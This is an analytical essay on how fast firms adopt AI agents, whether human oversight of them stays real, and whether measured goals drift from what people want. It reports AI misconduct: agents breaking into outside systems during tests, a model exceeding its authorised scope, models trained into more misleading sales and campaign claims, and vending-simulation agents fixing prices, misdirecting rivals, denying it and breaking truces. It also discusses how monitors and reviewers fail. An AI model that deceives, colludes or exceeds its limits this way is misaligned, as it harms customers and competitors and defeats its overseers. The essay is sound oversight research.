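Large firms are moving quickly. If they progressed as much in the next year as in the last, more than half would be past the pilot stage with at least one kind of agent. However, "scaling" can mean use in a single department, and no more than about 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any one business function. The survey's definition of an agent also covers any AI system that can plan and carry out several steps on its own, which includes much of stage 2. The share of firms with a whole process at stage 3 must therefore be below 40 percent, perhaps well below.

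Microsoft's figure is far higher. *Frontier Agent Platform*, Groeger's slides for customers, reports that 46 percent of those surveyed in 2025 said their organisation was already using agents to "fully automate workstreams". In the same year, IT Brief Australia quoted McKinsey's Michael Chui as saying that only about a quarter of respondents had begun scaling even one agent system, usually in one or two functions. Nearly half of firms can hardly have reached stage 3 if only a quarter were scaling any agent system. The people who answered Microsoft's question may have counted a task as small as sorting incoming email as a "workstream", and they may have interpreted "fully" loosely.

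Smaller firms cast doubt on the idea that competition forces every firm to automate. The wholesaler, with its two hundred employees, would probably belong to the group whose use of agents has not grown at all. If firms had to automate to survive, one might expect smaller ones either to adopt agents rapidly or to fail in large numbers. One year is too short to show that they can survive without agents, and few of them yet face a rival that runs on agents. Still, the pressure seems much weaker than in Critch's story.

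The profit figures also support the sceptics. Eighty percent of respondents who use AI at work said that it made them more productive, but the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit did not grow. Only 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. McKinsey treats redesign as the way to profit from AI, and it may be right, but the group had only 92 members, and a firm that already makes money from AI can more easily afford a redesign.

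Costs have not fallen as McKinsey's earlier talk of near-zero marginal cost might suggest. One respondent in five said operating costs had limited their firm's use of AI. Chui explains in the report that the price per token, the unit of text AI companies charge for, has dropped, but firms' token use has risen faster. In the earlier invoice example, computing cost 5 cents and human attention 15. An agent that uses more tokens on each invoice could reverse those proportions, and the finance director would then have less reason to remove the clerk.

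Job losses have also lagged behind expectations. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their firm's workforce within a year, and 14 percent now report that it did. If the same proportion of this year's predictions come true, about 17 percent will see cuts, compared with the 39 percent who expect them. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, looked at the whole economy and, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, found average growth, unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. So far there is little sign of the falling wages that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on, though they never claimed that wages had begun to fall.

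McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan concludes that adoption moves more slowly than the technology because organisations can absorb only so much change. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument, and for ordinary firms, the current evidence supports them on the speed of adoption.

### What AI companies report about themselves

The slow spread of agents among wholesalers and banks is less reassuring about the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the decisive handover happens inside one AI company. Such a company is the kind of firm most likely to avoid the usual delays, because it builds its own models instead of waiting for a vendor and employs people who are keen to use them.

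Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February. That is a very fast rise by the standards of surveys of firms. However, people still supervise the work, and Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. A model may not be a good judge of who was in charge of a project. The share of work at level 5, the highest on the scale, remained at zero.

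Narayanan replied that handing over tasks is different from automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He says many software teams now let AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers. These teams release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, leaving people the "interstitial" jobs between tasks, which are hard to define but keep the process working.

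A simple calculation shows how much those jobs could matter. Suppose that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, one step after another. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time that people's work used to take).

If AI takes over 26 percent of the work, research goes only 1.35 times as fast, compared with 10 times at 90 percent and 20 times at 95 percent. The formula is crude, since Anthropic's index may not measure time and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. But it supports Narayanan's point that delegation can grow a lot before progress changes much. It also shows why a company would be tempted to remove the last few people, since the final steps bring by far the largest gains.

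In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a name that suggests more than the company claims. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in the same month that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. On the common scale, this is stage 2, with the work done by a capable agent that still needs frequent help.

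The newest measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had extensive access to Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Shortly before, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

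METR's finding is better evidence than a company's rating of itself, but critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised two fair objections. Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that outsiders couldn't check it properly. The company's spending on computing power had also grown even faster than its models had improved, so the improvement may not be due to AI researchers. Narayanan also expects AI to master well-specified tasks first, so a doubling on those tasks is compatible with much slower improvement on the interstitial work.

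Few people claim that the feedback from AI to better AI already sustains itself. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

The sceptics have become more careful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI still. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that researchers were nowhere near it. They argued that it wouldn't produce superintelligence anyway, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the software, but they admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was stating this condition openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026)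 told a machine-learning conference that their framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

On control, Narayanan now sounds closer to the risk writers than to the vendors. He considers the human bottleneck essential and counts the delay it causes as a safeguard, whereas the company plans are designed to reduce that delay. People needn't approve every task, but they need enough chances to see what is happening and intervene. He thinks this balance could break down if AI research became a closed loop without people, and he would rather governments regulate that loop than limit computing power.

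## Whether human oversight stays real

AI agents work faster than people can check their work, and both company planners and risk writers expect this to make human oversight harder to maintain. McKinsey wants oversight that doesn't slow agents to human speed, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually weaken oversight. The two sides disagree about whether a firm can check its agents less and still know what they are doing.

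### A board that stops checking in

Critch has described how directors could give up their oversight without anyone deceiving them. In his example, a company has an automated chief executive that is highly aligned with its board. At first the directors hold regular check-ins, and their comments keep the system closer to what they want. Then they decide that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the system to act without checking in more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch points to competition law as one obstacle.

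The AI chief executive in this story obeys its board throughout. One reader asked why it wouldn't warn the directors where the industry was heading and help them look for a way out. Critch replied that by then the board would have told it to move too fast for such conversations. This is only partly convincing, because a board that drops its weekly meetings can still meet once a year, and an afternoon is long enough to deliver the warning. His better point is that the warning wouldn't help much, because a board that knows what is happening still can't slow its competitors down.

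The story also holds only if check-ins take a lot of time. A company could hold four long meetings a year and still keep up in a highly competitive market, but it couldn't keep up if a director had to sign every order. How much oversight competition would remove depends on how much time real checking takes.

### Seconds per decision

McKinsey's ratios imply between 10 and 50 agents for each human supervisor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent takes 20 actions an hour that are important enough to check, such as paying an invoice or raising a customer's credit limit. A supervisor who did nothing else would have

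3,600 seconds ÷ (number of agents × 20)

for each action. That is 18 seconds with 10 agents and 3.6 seconds with 50. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 20 an hour, which covers 10 percent of the actions in the first case and 2 percent in the second. The 20 is a guess, and agents that spend all day on one long task would leave her far more time. But at anything like this pace, she can't be in the loop for every action. Firms stretch her time by checking a sample, by sending her only the exceptions, and by having agents check one another.

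Sampling works well when faults are common. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how many random checks an auditor needs. If a share f of the work is faulty, the chance that n checks include at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The auditor needs 17 checks for a 99 percent chance of finding a fault when a quarter of the work is faulty, and 90 checks when 5 percent is faulty. Bodkin and colleagues are writing about AI research, but the arithmetic is the same for invoices. At one fault in a thousand, the wholesaler would need about 2,300 checks for even a 90 percent chance. By checking a sample, the finance director can therefore learn that her agents routinely misread credit notes, but she will probably miss a single forged invoice.

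Having people review only the exceptions seems to make the best use of their time. Microsoft has argued to American standards officials that agents should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Amazon's agent platform can either ask a user to confirm an action or hand back control so that the user can change the details or add context. These arrangements depend on exceptions being recognised. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent fooled by a forged invoice for a modest sum wouldn't pass it to a person, because the payment isn't high-impact and the agent isn't uncertain about it. Google DeepMind's researchers also expect attackers to target reviewers directly, by wearing them out with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

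AI agents have enough time to check other agents' work, but they may share the errors of the agents they check. Suppose that the wholesaler's agents make 1,000 errors in 100,000 payments. If a checking agent misses 10 percent of errors at random, 100 get through. But if both agents run on the same model, and 400 of the errors come from a type of document that this model always misreads, the checker misses all 400 plus 10 percent of the other 600, so 460 get through. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. It adds that if AI also helps to write the monitors and logging software, the oversight becomes another possible target for a misbehaving system. A firm can reduce the overlap by using a different model, fixed rules or outside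 records such as the supplier's own statement, which is a better check on a payment than a second review by the same model.

### What happened to code review

Software development is the best place to see what firms do when AI agents produce work faster than people can review it, because agents already write much of the code and firms have records of who checked it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before merging them into the product.

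*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company let the researchers analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This accounts for lasting differences between developers, but the developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, which could still bias the results.

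The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a smaller gain, about 1.5 times, to AI under their preferred method. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By spring 2026 |
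|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures don't prove that reviewers had stopped paying attention. Still, it looks as though reviewers could do only a fixed amount of detailed review and handled the extra work by clicking "approve".

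The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A vendor could fairly conclude that much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. He et al. see only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Some faults may also not have been undone because fewer people were reading the code and could notice them.

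Reviewers still gave AI-written changes some attention. They left about 9 percent more comments on them than on comparable changes by the same developer, and took about 20 percent longer from the first review to the merge. The company responded by letting some changes through on automated approval. This was a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other firms may move more slowly. But its managers faced the same choice as the board Critch describes, to wait for people or bypass them, and they increasingly chose to bypass them.

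Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes made with AI and 46 percent for the others. Part of the drop may reflect longer changes rather than less effort by reviewers, since the same number of comments on twice as much code halves the rate. Longer changes less easily explain a drop among accounts that used automation to submit 300 or more changes a quarter, where the share of changes reviewed by people fell from about half to less than 30 percent.

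Other research suggests that reviewers find plenty to discuss when they review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. But in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most of the changes that people made together with AI closed without any explicit review.

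AI companies have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, has published a ladder of AI adoption and places the company on the third step, where people handle only the exceptions. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that reviewers at such companies have so much work to check that they must either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more agents. It also predicts that oversight will weaken further as companies hand over more abstract tasks, because code is easier to test than a decision about which experiment to run.

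### How much an approval is worth

Psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews this work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Automation complacency is the drop in attention when a system usually works. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think that coding agents cause all of these problems and add "approval fatigue", because they keep interrupting their users to ask for permission.

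A laboratory study shows how this can happen even to people who know they should be checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and an AI agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

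Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

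This weakens the case for sampling too. If 5 percent of the items are faulty, a reviewer who recognises every fault she sees must check 45 items to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. If she recognises only 39 percent of the faults, she must check about 116.

Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants caught it half the time (12 of 24). If a correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a short burst of vigilance would fit the older research. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but firms could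 easily do the same by telling reviewers what they had missed.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before most actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its paid plans, so an automated check now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies the change partly by reporting that users had approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

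Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out what people would miss. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They stopped 143 commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

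The automated check missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of those, or about 5 percent. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. People and the check seem to have missed many of the same commands, so the problem of shared errors can also arise between a person and a machine.

The result probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. But even if real users caught three times as large a share of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also benefits when its agents can run for longer without asking for approval. It reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

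Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. The two rates don't measure the same skill, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she has spotted a danger. But the gap suggests that people think about what the agent should do next, while approving repeated requests to run commands with little thought. This supports moving people above the loop, as company roadmaps propose, provided that the plan accurately describes what the agent will do.

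Earlier data on real use support the same idea, but less strongly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. In about a third of cases, people interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing information, and in 17 percent they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

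In the same research, Claude judged that 73 percent of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for software developers had some human involvement, and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, though Anthropic couldn't see what happened inside its customers' own systems. People were involved in 67 percent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Most of what agents do is easy to undo for now, but nearly half of it is programming, and payments and loans are harder to reverse than edits to a file.

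### When a review pays

Even a firm whose reviewers are excellent may decide that it can do without them. If it considers only its own profit, it will review a decision when

c < p × d × L,

where c is the cost of the review, p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and L is what the firm loses when one gets through. The following figures are invented. At the wholesaler, a review costs $5, the clerk catches 80 percent of errors, and an error costs the firm $1,000. If 1 percent of the agents' decisions are wrong, each review saves $8 on average and is worth its cost. Then a better model halves the error rate to 0.5 percent. A review now saves $4, and the finance director has good reason to stop. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.625 percent.

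Suppose each error also costs someone else $2,000, perhaps a small supplier whose unpaid invoice leaves it short of money for wages. At the lower error rate, a $5 review still prevents $12 of harm on average. The agents have improved and nobody has been reckless, but the firm drops a review that would be well worth having because only $4 of the benefit goes to the wholesaler, while $8 goes to suppliers.

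Review is much harder to justify financially when reviewers are tired. If the clerk caught only 13.6 percent of errors, like Anthropic's testers, review would cost more than it saved whenever fewer than about 3.7 percent of decisions were wrong. If she worked after an automated check and caught as few additional errors as the testers did, each $5 review would save the firm about 6 cents, even with 1 percent of decisions wrong. The testers were reviewing commands in a coding test, and nobody knows whether their rates carry over to invoices. The pattern is still worrying, because heavy workloads make reviewers less effective, and their poor record then becomes a sound argument for removing them. A finance director could test her reviewers by planting forged invoices and counting how many they catch, which would help her decide whether to replace them or give them more time.

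The formula leaves out some benefits of review, so it understates how much review is worth keeping. One discovered error may reveal the same fault in thousands of other payments, so reviewing a small sample can help correct far more errors than the sample contains. Reviewing also maintains people's ability to review. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. A firm that counts only this month's savings ignores skills it may need in five years.

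Losses may also grow as agents take on larger decisions. If agents make only one error in a thousand decisions but each error costs $50,000, the same review, which catches 80 percent of errors, saves an average of $40 per decision. Profit-seeking firms would then move their reviewers from invoices to supplier contracts, much as in the company plans. This is the best economic reason to expect human oversight to last. It depends on reviewers judging contracts as well as they matched invoices, and on the firm bearing most of the loss when they miss an error.

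### What pushes back

Liability makes a firm bear more of the loss. If courts always made the wholesaler pay the supplier's $2,000, a review would save the firm the full $12 and the clerk would keep her job. The firm would also keep her if it expected to pay at least $250 of the $2,000, as it would if at least one in eight injured suppliers discovered the error and recovered the full amount. Liability is a much weaker incentive where victims rarely learn that an agent caused their loss, as with a mortgage that was legal but unwise.

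Accountability can also make individual reviewers more careful. Experiments by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But a firm can respond to liability by naming someone to take the blame for a system she couldn't control. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In the wholesaler's case, if a reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of errors, her $5 review wouldn't be worth paying for even under full liability. The firm would do better to buy automated checks or give reviewers fewer, more important decisions.

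Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, resist automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. The Act classifies AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the requirement would apply to McKinsey's mortgage bank, though probably not to the wholesaler's invoices.

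The law's weakness is that Article 14, as Bodkin and colleagues note, is vague about how much an overseer must understand. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks rarely address whether an overseer can realistically do what they require at each decision. A supervisor could have every control the Act requires and still have only 3.6 seconds per action. The duty has also been delayed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the obligations for high-risk systems, the first of which were due in August 2026, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Banks that redesign their lending around agents before then will find it expensive to put people back later.

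Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff couldn't use AI to answer. At least one of them would have to understand each important part of the design, the code and the reasons for the main choices. They wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, which no one can yet do. If the staff failed, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it.

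This would measure whether oversight is real or nominal more directly than counting approvals would. No frontier AI company has tried it, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that competitors would be tempted to weaken it. They think rules binding every company would be the strongest protection. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promised to test what its own staff understand.

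AI companies have also stopped work when they thought they were losing control, despite fierce competition. That is more restraint than Critch's story would lead one to expect. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised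 scope.

But they paused after obvious failures, and the loss of oversight usually gives no such signal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. After a break-in, a company's estimates of p and L both jump, and checking looks worthwhile. Two years without an incident would lower those estimates again, and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seem to have relaxed after a single correct task.

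Promises made in advance have held up less well. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critch's board reasons similarly when it says it would gladly keep its check-ins if the other boards kept theirs. Anthropic's pause that summer shows that it will still stop some work without a formal duty, but not that it would stop for months while a rival caught up, which is when the old pledge mattered most.

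## Whether measured goals stay tied to what people want

Supervisors can check only a fraction of what agents do, so companies judge agents mostly by their results. McKinsey starts redesigning a process from the outcome a company wants, and Microsoft suggests retraining a sales agent on the deals it has won and lost. Both treat measurement as a form of discipline, which is reasonable because without figures, a manager with fifty agents couldn't tell which were useful. Christiano worries that agents will learn to raise the figures in ways that help nobody. Whether they do depends on how easily they can raise the figures without doing useful work.

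### When chasing a number does harm

Suppose a bank wants to sell accounts that are good for its customers, but can only measure sales. It tries out several sales scripts and keeps the one with the highest score. Each script's score is

measure = value to customers + luck.

Let value and luck be independent, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. On average, half of any high score is then value and half is luck. If the bank tries 10 scripts, the winner has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected value of 1.1. If it tries 1,000, the winner scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The score flatters the script, but customers still gain from the wider search. So an imperfect measure isn't harmful just because it is imperfect. (If luck occasionally produced freakishly high scores, a wide search would mostly find the freaks, and the gain would shrink toward nothing.)

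Now change one assumption. What looked like luck is really pressure on the customer, and every unit of pressure that adds one unit to the score also takes away two units of value:

measure = helpfulness + pressure
value to customers = helpfulness − 2 × pressure.

The best of 10 scripts now has an expected value of −1.1, and the best of 1,000 has −2.3. The scores are still 2.2 and 4.6, so the bank's dashboard would look the same as before. In general, if each unit of pressure reduces the value to customers by c units, the earlier gains are multiplied by (1 − c). Trying more scripts still helps customers when c is one half, though only half as much. When c is above 1, it harms them, and the harm grows with the number of scripts tried.

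Sales targets can cause the same reversal when pressuring customers is the quickest way to sell. Suppose an adviser takes an hour to find a customer a suitable account, worth $50 to that customer. Pushing an unsuitable account on someone takes ten minutes and costs that person $20 in fees. The adviser works 40 hours a week and pushes unsuitable accounts only when she can't meet her target otherwise.

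| Weekly target | Suitable accounts | Pushed accounts | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | +$1,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | +$2,000 |
| 100 | 28 | 72 | −$40 |
| 240 | 0 | 240 | −$4,800 |

Raising the target from 20 to 40 doubles what customers gain. A manager who saw only those two rows could reasonably conclude that targets work and raise the target again.

An AI agent might remove the adviser's problem, because it could give every customer an hour's worth of advice at almost no cost, and this is an argument for the roadmaps. But the bank would then run out of customers who need an account. If 150 people a week would benefit from an account and the weekly target is 240, the agent can meet the target only by selling 90 accounts to people who would be better off without them.

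### Whether every incomplete measure fails

Some researchers make the more general claim that optimizing any incomplete measure far enough is bound to make things worse. The best-known proof is by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, the world has many good features that compete for limited resources, and the measure covers only some of them. They prove that maximizing the measure drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level, because moving resources from an unmeasured feature to a measured one raises the score. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, examines what this proof shows.

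This doesn't necessarily make people worse off. In one of Neth's examples, two features, x and y, count equally, and resources allow any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Let x be the bank's sales and y the quality of its advice. The best possible outcome is about 3.3 of each, or 6.6 in total. A bank that maximizes sales alone ends up with 4.25 for sales and 0 for advice, a total of 4.25. That is a loss if it started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. Whether the sales target does harm therefore depends on how well the bank was doing before.

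Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that is supposed to guarantee that maximizing a measure does harm. Neth objects that even then, harm follows only if the neglected features can fall far enough. The condition also excludes any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get, although a measure can fail on such a scale too. He proposes a condition he finds more plausible. It requires that something the measure leaves out is above its minimum today, and that losing it completely would leave people worse off than they are now, however much the measured things improved. Where that holds, maximizing the measure eventually does harm.

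The argument's main weakness is that the theorem shows only what happens eventually, not how quickly, and a bank might stop long before it reached the limit. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions. Neth accepts that measures often improve things in the short run, and that events outside the optimizer's control might prevent the worst outcomes, though he thinks it unwise to rely on this. A human sales manager has never had enough control over her staff to eliminate everything her target omits. Agents that follow a target more exactly would remove some of that accidental protection.

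### Models trained to win over an audience

The theory can't predict how often pressure or deception is the easiest way to a higher score. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two competing sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products. Another AI model played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the customers had thought. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

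After the models were trained, an AI judge compared new messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the results for the second kind of training. A win rate above 50 percent means the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
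|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

For example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, but the trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", which wasn't in the product description.

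Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading pitches, for example, rose from 23 in a thousand to 26. The changes sound larger in the abstract because it reports relative increases, and it sometimes pairs one model's gain with the other's rise in falsehoods.

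The design also made lying unusually safe, because the simulated customers saw only the two pitches. A real buyer would eventually receive the case and see that it was plastic. Still, the training made the pitches more attractive to people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of descriptions from the two versions of Llama, the participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

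### AI shopkeepers

A shop is a better test because shopkeepers have to live with the results of what they tell people. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let the AI model Claude run a small shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), Claude could research suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase wasn't profitable because Claude made mistakes and customers exploited its discounts. It did better in a second phase, after the organisers gave it a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional agents. They made these changes together, so nobody knows which one helped.

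In a similar test at the Wall Street Journal that December, one agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These early AI shopkeepers weren't ruthless in pursuit of profit and, if anything, gave in too easily.

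Real shops run slowly, and there are few of them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts only seven machines, all at AI companies or firms close to the industry. The start-up also runs a simulation, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They found that agents' performance often got worse over long periods, even though each step was very simple. The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and one vending machine, and its score is the money in its bank account after a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

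The newer models are far better at increasing the bank balance, and many of them deceive people to do it. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing scheme that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. In an Arena series in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14, according to Inc. Russia. When its rival Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and matched the price, Sol asked the organisers to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

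Opus 5 behaved worse overall. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later returned to similar schemes. Opus 5 still finished second by average final balance, which TechFeed puts at about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

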